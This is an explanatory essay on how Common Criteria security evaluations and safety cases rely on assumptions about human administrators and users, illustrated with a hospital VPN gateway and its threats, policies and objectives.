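# Assumptions about human operators in security evaluations and safety cases

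## Why the result of an assessment depends on the people who run the system

Security evaluations and safety cases are two established ways of judging whether a technical system is fit to rely on. Their conclusions hold only under certain conditions, many of which concern people. For example, the installer must follow the manual, the administrator must be competent and honest, and users must keep their passwords private. An *assumption* is a statement about the system's surroundings that the assessor accepts as true without testing it.

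Suppose a hospital buys a VPN gateway so that doctors can open patient records from home. A VPN (virtual private network) gives someone on the public internet an encrypted connection into a private network, and the gateway is the device at the private end. It checks who wants to connect, decrypts what they send and filters the traffic. The hospital's network administrator also works from home and manages the gateway over the internet. She creates accounts for new staff, closes the accounts of people who leave, sets the filtering rules and installs updates.

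Laboratory staff can learn a good deal by testing the gateway alone. They can present forged certificates, send malformed packets and check that the filter drops what the rules forbid. Even if the gateway passes every test, an attacker could trick the administrator into installing a remote-control program on her laptop, wait until she has logged in to the gateway, and create an account for himself. The gateway would behave as it did in the laboratory, carrying out a properly authenticated command from an administrator's session, and the attacker could then reach the patient records. More testing of the gateway would not have exposed this danger, because the weak point was a laptop in the administrator's house, which the laboratory staff did not examine.

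### Two kinds of assessment

The Common Criteria (2022) are the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products (ISO/IEC 15408). The *evaluated system* (the standard's term is "target of evaluation") is the product, or the part of it that the evaluation covers. Everything outside it, including people, is the *operational environment*. An evaluation starts from the *security target*, a document that sets out the threats to a particular product, the assumptions about its environment and the requirements the product must meet. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* that the vendor writes the security target, a licensed laboratory tests the product against it, and a national certification authority issues the certificate. Other countries in the recognition arrangement, which had 31 members in March 2021, accept that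 certificate.

Vendors can usually start from a *protection profile*, a reusable statement of threats, assumptions and requirements for a whole type of product. The Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2023) covers gateways and similar equipment, and its assumptions include A.PHYSICAL_PROTECTION, A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR and A.REGULAR_UPDATES. Representatives of industry, government agencies, test laboratories and universities draft this profile together, and they published a new version as ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025). NIAP, which runs the American scheme, publishes an add-on for gateways. This *PP-Module for VPN Gateways* (2023) has a further section of assumptions.

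A certificate means only that this version of the gateway, in the configurations its guidance allows, met the requirements in its security target. Many certificates also carry an assurance level from 1 to 7. Sun and colleagues point out that this number indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. The Common Criteria supporting document for VPN gateways lists the functions that evaluators examine, including audit records, cryptography, security management and packet filtering, all of which belong to the device. The standard assigns part of the security work to the environment, but the evaluation does not establish whether any particular hospital does that part.

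A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. It starts with a main claim, for instance that remote access to records does not endanger patients, and breaks it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as test reports, incident records or training records. Safety cases have a long history in nuclear power, rail and offshore oil, and researchers have more recently proposed them for frontier AI. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes the safety case, and a regulator or an internal board uses it to decide whether to let the system operate.

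A Common Criteria evaluation places the administrator outside its boundary from the start, whereas a safety case may include a claim that she is competent, with her training record as evidence. But that record shows only that she passed a course, so how she will act during an overnight outage is still an assumption.

### Specification, assumptions and requirement

Both assessments rest on the same piece of logic. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked it out in the 1990s for a different purpose, that of explaining what a software requirement is. Zave gives a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", as its mature statement. In the notation that *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) uses, the formula is

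K, S ⊢ R

R is the set of requirements, the conditions that people want to hold in the world. S is the specification, which describes what the machine does. K is the set of assumptions about the world around the machine. The sign ⊢ means that one can prove the right side from the left. The Common Criteria contain the same inference, that a correct product combined with a correct operational environment counters the threats.

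K is in the formula because a machine controls only a small part of what its owners care about. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants no more entries than payments. The controlling computer cannot detect an entry, and it can neither make visitors insert coins nor stop them, but it can lock the barrier. Locking is enough only because of two facts about the turnstile: nobody can push a locked barrier, and nobody gets in without pushing. The zoo also wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter, but a visitor who has paid may be unable or unwilling to push, so a specification can guarantee only that the machine will not prevent entry.

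A gateway can refuse an unknown user, but it cannot make an administrator close an account when a nurse resigns. The result of a security assessment therefore depends partly on whether the administrator does so.

For the hospital, the formula might be filled in as follows.

- **R:** From outside the hospital, only people whom the hospital has authorised reach its internal network.
- **S:** The gateway opens a tunnel only to someone who presents valid credentials for an enabled account. It enables or disables accounts only on a command from an authenticated administrator's session.
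- **K1:** Nobody uses an account except its owner.
- **K2:** The administrator enables accounts only for authorised people, and disables an account as soon as its owner's authorisation ends.
- **K3:** Every command in the administrator's session comes from the administrator.

Suppose someone has reached the network from outside. By S, this person presented valid credentials for an enabled account, and the account is enabled because of a command in the administrator's session. By K3, the administrator gave that command, and by K2, she gave it for someone who was authorised and still is. By K1, that is the same person who connected. So the person is authorised, as R requires.

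The first step of the proof assumes, without saying so, that the person came in through the gateway. The proof therefore needs another premise, K4, that there is no other way in from outside. K4 is false if a department plugs in its own router or a manufacturer maintains a scanner over a separate line. It is easy to omit because people don't think of it as a fact about the gateway. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) traces some security failures to unstated assumptions like this one that did not hold in practice. Writing out the proof is one way to find such assumptions.

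In the attack through the laptop, K3 is false and R fails, although the gateway still does everything in S. The inference from K and S to R is still valid, so the evaluators reasoned correctly, and the gateway would pass their tests again. R can also fail because of neglected updates. If the administrator leaves an old version running and someone finds a flaw in it, the gateway in the hospital may no longer meet S, even though it passed the laboratory's tests.

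Accidents outside computer security have followed the same pattern. An essay on AI and software engineering, *tl;dr* (2024), describes an aircraft whose software treated the plane as on the ground only if its wheels were turning above a certain speed. The wheels aquaplaned on a wet runway, and the assumption failed. Checking the software more carefully against its specification would not have helped.

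Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the point to machine learning, where a requirement can fail even though the specification appears correct, because the assumptions about the environment were incomplete or unrealistic. When they test a car's automatic braking in simulation, they count a missed pedestrian as a valid failure only if the scene lies within the conditions that the designers set. Outside those conditions, they record a breach of the assumptions. This distinction helps whoever has to repair the system. Under the same classification, though, the attack on the hospital is not a failure of the gateway, and the gateway's developer could truthfully say so even though the patient records are gone.

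A better gateway, for example one that requires a second person to approve every new account, would probably have stopped the attacker. But that gateway is a different S, and its proof needs a different K, in which the second person reads each request before approving it.

An assumption can also be false without causing visible harm. If a surgeon lends her login to a colleague who has his own authorisation, K1 is false. R still holds, but the hospital has lost its reason for believing it. This can go on for years, and the absence of incidents will look like confirmation.

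*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) also requires K and S to be consistent with each other, since anything can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose the developer changes the gateway to accept administrative commands only from a console in the server room, while K still describes an administrator who works entirely from home and closes people's accounts on the day they leave. As soon as one person leaves, K and S cannot both be true, so the proof of R, though still formally valid, gives no reason to believe R.

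The proof also does not support its premises. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) describes "satisfaction arguments" as having two layers, a formal outer argument like the one above and an informal inner argument that supports the outer argument's claims. For K2, the inner argument might cite the administrator's training, her workload and how the hospital tells her who has left. A safety case can include this inner argument, but a Common Criteria evaluation considers only the outer argument for claims about the environment.

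The inner argument is harder to make for people than for turnstiles. Jackson and Zave rely on properties that hold whatever the machine does, which a locked barrier has and an administrator does not. If the gateway logs her out every five minutes, she may well store her password in a script, and then a change to S has changed whether K is true. Researchers also disagree about what kind of statement K2 is. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, Zave and Jackson count assumptions as descriptions of the world, while Axel van Lamsweerde, another requirements researcher, generally treats them as prescriptions for parts of the environment. "The administrator disables accounts when people leave" has the form of a description, but in practice it works as an instruction, which somebody must be entitled to give.

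### The people involved and who has authority over them

The word "user" is too broad to capture some of the differences that matter here. In the Common Criteria, it covers any human or technical system that interacts with the product from outside. The table separates six roles, and the last three are all *operators*, people who administer, use or supervise the system while it is in service.

| Role | In the gateway example | Who has authority over them |
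|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that makes the gateway and writes its security target | Its own management; the certification authority can refuse it a certificate |
| Evaluator | The laboratory staff who test the gateway | The laboratory; the certification authority monitors the quality of their work |
| Deployer | The hospital, which puts the gateway into service and answers for its operators | Its board, regulators and the courts |
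| Administrator | The employee who manages accounts, rules and updates | The deployer |
| End user | A doctor who connects from home | The deployer, usually through a different line of management |
| Supervisor | The security officer who reads the gateway's logs and can order an account closed | The deployer |

The developer writes the assumptions about operators, but the operators work for somebody else. The developer can change the design, write clear guidance and put conditions in the contract of sale, but it cannot discipline the employees of a hospital that buys the product. The evaluator cannot discipline them either, and its verdict concerns the product. The Common Criteria leave it to the buyer to make the environment match the assumptions. They give the example of an employer who writes penalties for malicious behaviour into administrators' contracts, which is outside the evaluation.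 They also don't cover accreditation, the decision to let a product operate in its full setting, including its non-IT parts. Whoever makes that decision has to judge the people separately.

Most of the authority therefore lies with the deployer, though not always with the person the assumption names. K2 is about the administrator, but she cannot meet it alone, because she relies on the personnel department to tell her when a nurse resigns. K1 is about doctors, and although the administrator can suspend a surgeon's account, only the surgeon's own superior can order the surgeon to stop lending the login. That superior may never have seen the security target. Authority over K3 depends on who owns the laptop. If the hospital issues it, the hospital can restrict what runs on it. If the administrator works for an outside contractor on the contractor's equipment, the hospital has only the powers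 its contract gives it.

The security officer outranks the administrator on security matters and can order her to close an account. But he relies on the gateway's logs to know what she has done, and if her privileges let her edit them, his supervision depends on her honesty.

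## Writing down human behaviour as an assumption, a policy or a threat

An administrator who can edit the gateway's logs can hide her actions from the security officer. In the security target, the developer has to address this as an assumption that administrators are honest, a policy that the hospital forbids anyone to edit logs, or a threat from dishonest administrators that the gateway must counter. These choices lead to different products and different tests.

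In the Common Criteria, security targets and protection profiles contain a *security problem definition*, made up of threats, organisational security policies and assumptions. This definition is axiomatic, meaning that the standard does not cover how the author arrived at it. A profile with threats needs no policies, and any profile can omit assumptions. This leaves a great deal to the author's judgement, and according to the standard, the usefulness of an evaluation's results depends strongly on the quality of the definition.

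### The elements of a security problem definition

A *threat* is an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset, such as the hospital's patient records. The agent can be a hacker, an ordinary user, a computer process or an accident, and the author can describe its expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. A threat doesn't have to be malicious, so an administrator who deletes the wrong filtering rule can be part of one. The standard's own examples include a system administrator who violates users' privacy and a hacker paid to copy confidential files.

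The evaluated system, the operational environment or both must counter each threat. They can do this by removing the threat, making an attack harder, deterring the attacker, keeping back-ups, or making sure that someone always notices a successful attack in time to respond. This range of options matters for threats from administrators, because a product that cannot stop an administrator from abusing her position may still be able to expose her.

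An *organisational security policy* is a rule, procedure or guideline imposed in the operational environment. A legislature, a regulator or the organisation that controls the environment can make one. The policy may apply to the evaluated system, the environment or both. One of the standard's examples allows only people with administrator privileges and a particular clearance to manage a department's file server. The author can record a policy without describing an attacker. If the law required the hospital to keep access logs for ten years, for example, the author wouldn't have to describe anyone who might want to delete them.

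In the standard, an assumption is a condition on the operational environment that the evaluated system relies on to provide its security functions. If the environment doesn't meet the condition, the system may not be able to provide all of them. Assumptions can concern the physical surroundings, connections to other equipment or personnel. The standard gives three examples about personnel: users are trained well enough to operate the system, users are approved to see information classified as National Secret, and users will not write down their passwords. The last is much harder to confirm than the other two. An employer can look up a clearance, and training at least leaves a record, but a hospital can't find out whether any of its several hundred doctors keep a password on paper at home.

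The standard allows assumptions only about the environment, because evaluators accept assumptions without testing them and an evaluation is meant to check claims about the product. If a developer could write "it is assumed that the gateway rejects forged certificates", the laboratory would have to accept a claim the hospital wants it to test. In the notation K, S ⊢ R, the developer would have moved part of S into K, and the proof of R would still be valid even though nobody had checked the gateway.

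Because people are always part of the environment, a developer can record almost any human behaviour as an assumption, even where a better product would have made it unnecessary.

### One fact, recorded in three ways

Suppose the gateway's developer knows that a careless or hostile administrator might enable an account for someone who has no right to one. The table shows how the developer could record this.

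| Recorded as | Possible wording | What the developer takes on | What remains for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | An administrator, by mistake or on purpose, enables an account for an unauthorised person | The gateway's share of the defence, such as holding each new account until a second person approves it | The rest of the defence, such as finding a second person who reads the requests |
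| Policy | Two authorised people shall approve every new account | The approval function, if the policy applies to the gateway | Appointing the approvers, or the whole policy if it applies only to the hospital |
| Assumption | Administrators enable accounts only for authorised people | Nothing in the gateway | Everything |

Calling the behaviour a threat doesn't by itself oblige the developer to build anything. The tracing rules require only that some objective for the product or its environment addresses each threat, so the author can leave the entire defence to the environment. The hospital would then be hardly better off than under an assumption, but it would know from the security target that someone had thought about a hostile administrator, and it could ask what the defence was.

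A policy is more specific about the remedy, so the developer can't substitute a different safeguard, such as a weekly report of new accounts, even if that would work better in a hospital with one administrator on duty at night. But nobody has to agree on how likely the administrator is to misbehave, because the rule applies simply because someone with authority made it.

If the security target treats administrators' behaviour as an assumption, it states that they are neither careless nor hostile, even though some may be, and leaves the hospital to make that true.

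### The trusted administrator in the network device profile

The Common Criteria profile for network devices assumes, under the name A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR, that a device's security administrators can be trusted and "act in the best interest of security for the organization". This includes having appropriate training, following policy and the guidance documents, choosing strong enough passwords and having no malicious intent. If the device uses certificates to authenticate others, administrators are also assumed to fully validate the certificate of any certification authority before the device relies on it. The device is not expected to be able to defend itself against a malicious administrator who actively works to bypass its security. ND iTC lists version 4.0 of the profile, dated 25 November 2025, as current.

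The assumption therefore combines several claims that could fail separately. The hospital may have known its administrator for fifteen years and have good reason to believe she is honest. That history gives it much less reason to believe that she checks every new authority's certificate through a separate channel, because the task is tedious and an honest person can skip it when busy. If she skips it, part of the assumption is false, although most people would still call her a trusted administrator.

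The profile also assumes that she regularly installs the vendor's updates for known vulnerabilities and makes sure that nobody can recover keys or passwords from equipment the hospital throws away. The assumption about discarded equipment is worded as something she "must ensure", which makes it openly an instruction, as van Lamsweerde's view of assumptions would suggest. Another assumption is that administrators won't install unrelated software on the device, even if the platform has an interface that would let them. This assumption about people takes the place of a technical restriction. If a developer removed the interface, the administrator's inclinations would matter much less.

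The hospital may also have to trust more people depending on how it runs the gateway. A *virtual* network device is software that runs in a virtual machine on a shared computer, and for such devices the profile also assumes a trusted administrator for the underlying virtualisation system. In many organisations this is a different person, who may work for another company. The profile also allows the virtualisation system to be included in the evaluated system, and suggests that its administrators then be treated as administrators of the device.

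The profile generally contains no requirements to mitigate the threats associated with these assumptions, but some of the same weaknesses also appear in its list of threats. For example, administrators are trusted to choose strong passwords, but one listed threat is that an attacker exploits a weak administrative password. The profile therefore sets requirements for password lengths and available characters on devices that use passwords, and it requires devices that accept passwords for remote administration to act after a certain number of consecutive failures. Administrators are also supposed to follow the guidance, but another listed threat is that an attacker gets in through a misconfiguration without the administrator's knowledge.

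The profile also covers malicious actions from an administrator's session under that second threat, which it calls T.UNDETECTED_ACTIVITY. To counter the threat, it requires an audit trail. The device must record security-related events, protect the stored records and be able to send them to another machine. These records could help to catch a malicious administrator, though the profile doesn't require the device to stop one. At the hospital, the security officer could read a copy of the logs that the gateway's administrator cannot alter, as long as the administrator doesn't also manage the machine that holds the copy.

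The profile's only organisational security policy requires the device to display a banner with restrictions of use, legal agreements or similar information, to which administrators consent by accessing the device. A laboratory can confirm that the banner appears, but the policy does not cover whether any administrator reads it or behaves differently afterwards.

### A profile that treats the administrator as a threat

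Some products give their administrators so much power that an author might not want to assume they can be trusted. A public key infrastructure (PKI) issues the digital certificates with which people and machines prove their identity. Whoever controls its signing key can create a convincing identity for anybody. Suppose a profile for a PKI's secure kernel, the small protected core that holds the signing key, listed administrative errors and hostile administrators as threats and relied on the product for most of the defence. The table compares the network device profile with this imagined one.

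| Behaviour | Network device profile | Imagined PKI kernel profile |
|---|---|---|
| The administrator is hostile | Assumes no malicious intent; requires audit records of activity | Threat: the kernel signs nothing until two people approve |
| The administrator makes a mistake | Assumes training and adherence to guidance; names misconfiguration as a way in for attackers | Threat: the kernel checks each change against fixed rules and can restore the previous settings |
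| The administrator forgets a task | Assumes regular updates and careful disposal of equipment | Threat: the kernel stops issuing certificates if its list of revoked ones is out of date |
| The administrator installs other software | Assumes that she will not, even if an interface permits it | Threat: the kernel runs only software that its developer has signed |
| The administrator hides what she did | Requires the device to protect its records and to be able to send them elsewhere | Threat: only a separate auditor can manage the records |

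The laboratory would have far more to test under the imagined profile. It could try to obtain a signature with only one approval, load unsigned software or use an administrator's account to delete an audit record. The network device profile does not require the device to resist a determined administrator, so the laboratory has no comparable test of what she can do.

Even so, the kernel's security depends on assumptions about people. Two administrators who conspire can approve a false certificate, and an approver who never reads the requests can approve one without any conspiracy. The profile would need to include the assumption that at least one of the two is honest and attentive, and that the auditor looks at the records. This assumption is weaker, and so safer, than assuming that every administrator is trustworthy, but it requires the deployer to provide a second administrator and an auditor.

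There are good reasons for the two profiles to differ. The network device profile sets out a baseline of common security functions for routers, switches, firewalls and gateways. A rule that two people must approve each change might suit a signing key that staff use a few times a day, but it would seriously hinder someone trying to restore the network during an outage.

### How much trust the standard expects

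According to a note to the Common Criteria's definition of "administrator", not all protection profiles and security targets assume the same level of trust for administrators. Typically, however, they assume that administrators always follow the policies in the security target, some of which may concern the product and others its environment. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), a list of corrections from the board that maintains the standard, reprints the note and changes only a cross-reference.

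Taken literally, "at all times" is a demanding condition, because one lapse, such as a tired administrator approving something she should have questioned, is enough to make it false. The condition can also be very weak, since it depends on what policies the security target contains. The only policy in the network device profile concerns the banner, and an administrator could comply with it while copying patient records for a friend. That is presumably one reason why the profile includes a separate and much broader assumption, which refers to training, guidance and intent as well as policy.

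The note also doesn't define levels of trust. Assurance levels grade the thoroughness of an evaluation, but there is no similar grade for how much the result depends on the administrator. To compare a gateway with a PKI kernel on this point, a hospital has to read the assumptions and threats for both.

### Whether to assume a trusted administrator

Somebody has to be able to create accounts, install updates and change the filtering rules. If the gateway could refuse an administrator's command because it looked suspicious, somebody else would need the power to overrule the refusal, and the hospital would have to trust that person instead. Adding people and approvals can reduce how much depends on any one person, but the product must eventually accept an instruction as legitimate. An author who assumes a trusted administrator says openly where that happens.

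The other argument for trust is that separate roles, second approvals and independent auditors all need staff and slow down urgent work. A small hospital with one network administrator might respond to a two-person rule by giving her both accounts. It would then have the expense of the rule without the protection, and its logs would show two approvals for every change even though one person gave both. It is reasonable to leave such measures out of the minimum requirements in a profile that is supposed to apply to almost every network device.

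However, the administrator can do the most damage. Her knowledge of the system and her legitimate access give her opportunities that an outsider would have to work for, and a deployer can be wrong about the people it hires. The same problem applies to AI developers' staff. An evaluation that assumes good intent gives the deployer no evidence about what would happen if an insider were hostile, and the assumption doesn't make a hostile insider any less likely.

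Mistakes are a separate problem, because people of good character make them too. The arguments for trusting somebody with authority concern power and motive, so they give no reason to expect that the person will never type the wrong address or forget to remove a temporary rule. Training makes such errors rarer, but assuming training in a profile does not show that the remaining errors are harmless.

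Stolen credentials further weaken the case for trusting administrators. A valid command looks the same at the gateway whether the administrator or a thief sent it. A measure that limits a hostile administrator, such as a second approval from a different person on a different machine, would therefore also limit a thief using an honest administrator's account. If an author leaves the measure out because administrators are trustworthy, the deployer also loses the protection against thieves, which the administrators' trustworthiness does not replace.

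The certificate also gives network device vendors little incentive to do better. The profile requires *exact conformance*, which means evaluators assess only the functions the profile covers. A vendor could add two-person approval to its gateway and sell the feature, but an evaluation against this profile would not show that it worked unless a permitted add-on module required it.

Together, these arguments support trusting an administrator's intentions for an ordinary network device, where the alternative is burdensome and somebody must be in charge. They don't support assuming that she makes no mistakes or always controls her account. An author can assume good intentions and still record mistakes and loss of account control as threats, as the network device profile does in part.

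### An honest administrator who is deceived

Suppose a caller claims to be from the hospital's personnel department and asks the administrator to create an account for a new radiologist. The request looks normal, so she creates the account, and the caller uses it to access patient records. K3 from the previous section's proof is true because she gave the command herself, but K2 is false because she enabled an account for someone who was not authorised.

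Whether the trusted administrator assumption is also false depends on the hospital's procedures. If its policy was to call the personnel department back before creating an account, and she didn't, the assumption was false. But the attacker may have broken into the department's telephone system and answered the return call. In that case she was trained, followed the policy and meant well, so the assumption about her conduct was true, and the hospital still lost its records. An author who relied on the assumption to rule out unauthorised accounts would have left a gap, because an administrator can follow the policy and still create one if she is given false information.

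The Common Criteria profile for network devices treats other deceptions in different ways. It lists two of them as threats that the device must counter. An attacker could pretend to be the device so that the administrator logs in to the wrong machine, so the device has to provide a secure channel for remote administration. An attacker could also offer her a doctored update, so the device must validate updates cryptographically, and deceiving her is not enough to get a false one installed. If the attacker instead persuades her to load the certificate of a false certification authority, the profile relies on her to have validated it.

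Where the author should record the danger depends more on whether the product can independently check the facts than on whether an honest administrator has been deceived. The gateway can check the signature on an update, but it can't check whether a radiologist exists unless the developer connects it to the personnel records. That connection would be a reason to record the false request as a threat and to divide the defence between the gateway and the hospital.

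### An honest administrator whose account is stolen

Suppose the administrator has made no mistake, but an attacker obtains the private key she uses to log in. Her intentions and competence are unchanged, so the trusted administrator assumption may remain true even while the attacker uses her account. The assumption therefore does little to establish who is giving the commands.

The network device profile treats the theft of an administrator's key differently depending on where it happened. Its threats include impersonating an administrator, replaying her session and obtaining or replacing her credentials, and the device has to protect the keys and passwords it stores. For the administrator's private keys on other equipment, the profile has a separate assumption, A.ADMIN_CREDENTIALS_SECURE, that the platform that stores them protects them. The product has failed if the attacker extracts the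 key from the gateway, but if he copies it from her laptop, the failure is in the assumption, and the laboratory had no reason to examine the laptop.

The attack in the previous section, in which a remote-control program waited for the administrator to log in, is harder to classify. The attacker did not need to copy her key, which could have stayed on a well-protected smart card throughout, so on a narrow reading A.ADMIN_CREDENTIALS_SECURE was also true. Yet K3 was false, because someone else issued the commands in her session. The hospital therefore needs a stronger condition than the one in the profile, requiring the laptop to protect the session as well as the key. The audit trail would have recorded the new account under the administrator's name, so the security officer would have had to ask her about it to learn that anything was wrong.

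An unfinished Common Criteria template, whose assumptions are written for an operating system, handles this more carefully. It assumes that users are not hostile or wilfully negligent, but adds that malicious software could act as the user, so requirements to confine such software remain in scope. The assumption therefore covers the person but not everything done under her name. The template assumes that administrators are not hostile, wilfully negligent or careless, but it has no corresponding sentence about software that acts as the administrator. If the gateway's security target included such a sentence, the hospital could go on trusting its administrator, and the developer would still have to consider what a program on her laptop could do with her session.

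## Dividing security objectives between the system and its environment

After recording a danger as a threat, a policy or an assumption, the developer uses the next part of the security target to list *security objectives*, which state what must be done about it and by whom. The evaluated system must achieve the *system objectives*, and its surroundings, including the people in them, must achieve the *environment objectives*. For the hospital's gateway, rejecting a doctored update could be a system objective, and reading the logs every day could be an environment objective. Clause 7.2 of the Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) contains the rules for writing both.

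### What the objectives have to do

Clause 7.2 requires the objectives to state a solution to the security problem, divide that solution between the system and its environment, and show that the two parts together solve the whole problem.

The developer states the solution in ordinary language and without much detail, so that a knowledgeable customer can follow it. The hospital's security officer should be able to read the objectives without learning the standard's notation for technical requirements.

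The standard puts very different measures in the single category of environment objectives. Its examples include providing a workstation with a particular version of Linux, training all human users before they work with the product, and letting maintenance staff near it only when an administrator accompanies them. An IT department can install the right version of Linux in an afternoon and check it at any time, but accompanying maintenance staff on every visit takes somebody's time for as long as the hospital owns the product.

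If the environment has several physical sites with different properties, the standard recommends a separate list of objectives for each. The hospital's gateway is in a server room, but its administrator works from home, so a developer who followed this advice would have had to list objectives for her house and laptop. Nobody had considered those objectives before the attack that began on her laptop.

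### The tracing rules

To show that the two parts solve the whole problem, the developer first links each objective to the threats, policies or assumptions that it helps to address. The standard calls these links *tracing* and sets three rules:

- Every objective traces to at least one threat, policy or assumption.
- Every threat, policy and assumption has at least one objective tracing to it.
- System objectives may trace to threats and policies, but never to assumptions. Environment objectives may trace to all three.

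The rules prevent the developer from listing a function that addresses no stated problem, or from naming a threat and leaving it unaddressed. System objectives can't trace to assumptions because assumptions apply only to the environment.

Each assumption therefore needs at least one environment objective, which makes someone responsible for making it true. For example, an author who follows the Common Criteria writes down both the assumption that "users are trained well enough to operate the gateway" and the objective that "the hospital shall train users before they connect".

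An environment objective can trace to a threat or a policy instead of an assumption, so a hospital that reads only the list of assumptions may miss some of what its staff are supposed to do.

Tracing shows only that each item has an objective. The developer must also justify the links by arguing that achieving all the objectives traced to each threat, policy or assumption would counter that threat, enforce that policy or uphold that assumption. In the standard's example, the threat is that someone reads confidential information sent from A to B. An objective that the product keeps this information confidential counters the threat directly, and the justification is one sentence long.

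If all the justifications are sound, achieving all the objectives solves the whole problem. This is the inference K, S ⊢ R again, with the environment objectives as K. The assumptions now appear in R, among the things that the proof establishes. This doesn't mean that anyone has confirmed them, since each assumption is supported only by an environment objective, which the evaluators take as achieved.

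### The gateway worked through

Suppose the developer sells mainly to hospitals and writes a security target with two threats, one policy and three assumptions about people. In the table, T, P and A stand for threats, policies and assumptions, O for system objectives and E for environment objectives. A real security target would refer to customers in general instead of "the hospital".

| Item | System objective | Environment objective | Justification |
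|---|---|---|---|
| **T1:** An attacker persuades the administrator to install a doctored update | **O1:** The gateway installs an update only if it carries the developer's valid signature | None | The gateway rejects the doctored update even if she accepts it |
| **T2:** Someone in an administrator's session enables an account for an unauthorised person and uses it unnoticed | **O2:** The gateway sends a record of every account change to a separate log server, and no administrator can switch this off | **E1:** The gateway's administrators have no access to the log server. **E2:** Every day, the security officer compares new accounts with the list of authorised people and has the wrong ones closed | The officer finds the account within a day, from a record that the intruder could not alter through the administrator's access |
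| **P1:** A person's remote access ends on the day the hospital withdraws authorisation | **O3:** The gateway refuses connections to disabled accounts and closes any tunnels they have open | **E3:** The personnel department tells the administrator the same day, and she disables the account at once | The account is disabled that day, and a disabled account gives no access |
| **A1:** Administrators know how to follow the gateway's guidance | None possible | **E4:** The hospital gives people administrator accounts only after they pass a practical test on the guidance | Every administrator has shown that she can follow it |
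| **A2:** Administrators choose strong passwords | None possible | **E5:** The hospital ensures that administrators choose strong passwords | E5 repeats A2 as a duty |
| **A3:** Users do not lend their accounts | None possible | **E6:** The hospital ensures that users do not lend their accounts | E6 repeats A3 as a duty |

The table follows all three rules, but the justifications differ in quality. The justification for T1 is strong because it doesn't depend on how the administrator behaves. The justification for T2 relies on the standard's broad notion of countering a threat, which includes detecting an attack in time to respond. An intruder could still copy records for most of a day, and the developer would have to argue that detection after that long is soon enough. The standard gives insuring an asset as an example of mitigating a threat's effects, so a threat can count as countered even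 if the attack succeeds.

T2 also shows why tracing isn't sufficient. If the developer deleted E2, O2 and E1 would still trace to the threat, and the table would still satisfy the rules. But nobody would have to read the records, so the justification would fail.

E2 is probably the most laborious duty in the table, yet none of the three assumptions mentions it. It requires a competent person every day, including weekends, and somebody to keep a list of authorised people up to date.

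The justification for A1 has a gap, because an administrator who passed the test four years ago may have forgotten much of the guidance, which the developer may also have rewritten since. The developer could close the gap by requiring a new test every year, at the hospital's expense. A similar gap exists between two of the standard's own examples, although the standard doesn't present them as a pair. One is an assumption that users are trained sufficiently to operate the product. The other is an objective that they receive appropriate training, from which they may learn little.

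For A3, the developer has to choose between two unsatisfactory wordings. The first is "The hospital forbids users to lend their accounts". The hospital can do this, but it doesn't uphold the assumption, because a surgeon may ignore the ban. The second is "The hospital ensures that users do not lend their accounts". This does uphold the assumption, and the tracing rules favour it, but no hospital can guarantee it. The same difficulty arises with many objectives about people, because an organisation has more control over its rules and training than over what its staff do.

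### Why only the system objectives become requirements

After writing the objectives, the developer translates O1, O2 and O3 into *security functional requirements*, which describe in a standardised language what the gateway does. Each system objective needs at least one requirement, each requirement must trace back to a system objective, and the developer must again argue that the requirements are sufficient to meet the objectives. E1 to E6 remain in ordinary language because, according to the Common Criteria, nobody evaluates the environment and so nobody needs a description to evaluate it against.

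The standard gives two reasons for translating the system objectives: to state precisely what the laboratory evaluates, and to let readers compare security targets by different authors. The environment objectives are not translated, so they have neither benefit.

The difference in precision can be large. The standard's catalogue has a template for failed logins with a blank for the number of attempts, and a developer writing a security target must fill in every blank. In one of the standard's examples, the number is three. The developer therefore can't write that the gateway reacts after "several" failures, but can write that administrators receive "appropriate" training. A hospital choosing between two gateways could compare their limits on failed logins, but couldn't tell whether their developers meant the same thing by "appropriate" training.

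The catalogue also helps authors notice omissions. Many functional requirements have *dependencies*, which are other requirements that the author generally has to include. E2 depends on other things too, since the officer needs a current list of authorised people, a deputy for his holidays and the authority to have accounts closed. But the developer doesn't build environment objectives from the catalogue, so has no listed dependencies as a reminder to write these needs down.

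If the security target includes the standard's requirements for guidance documents, the gateway's manuals must fully reflect the environment objectives, and the evaluators assess the manuals. They can therefore find that a manual omits the daily check of new accounts, but not that the hospital isn't doing the check.

The standard gives three reasons for leaving the environment unevaluated. Its methods suit the development and production of IT, assessing every safeguard would take too much time and money, and another evaluation may already have covered some of them. The third reason can apply to a firewall in front of the gateway, which may have its own certificate, but it hardly applies to people such as the hospital's administrator, whom no laboratory has certified. The case for leaving people out therefore has to rest on the first two reasons. The laboratory also often examines a product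 before most of its customers have bought it, so it couldn't observe their staff.

### Moving the password rule across the line

A developer can move the boundary between the system and its environment by having the system do some of the work previously left to people. A2 is a good candidate because a gateway can check password length more reliably than a hospital can.

The developer can't just add a system objective to the row for A2, because a system objective must trace to something, and it can't be an assumption. To make the gateway responsible, the developer must first change the problem definition by adding either a policy on password length or the threat that somebody might guess a password. The next table adds the threat.

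| Part of the security target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | **A2:** Administrators choose strong passwords | **T3:** An attacker guesses an administrator's password. The developer deletes A2 |
| System objective | None | **O4:** The gateway rejects short administrator passwords and locks an account after repeated failures |
| Environment objective | **E5:** The hospital ensures that administrators choose strong passwords | **E5, revised:** The hospital ensures that administrators avoid obvious passwords and ones they use elsewhere |
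| Functional requirements | None | A minimum of 15 characters, and a lock after five failed attempts |
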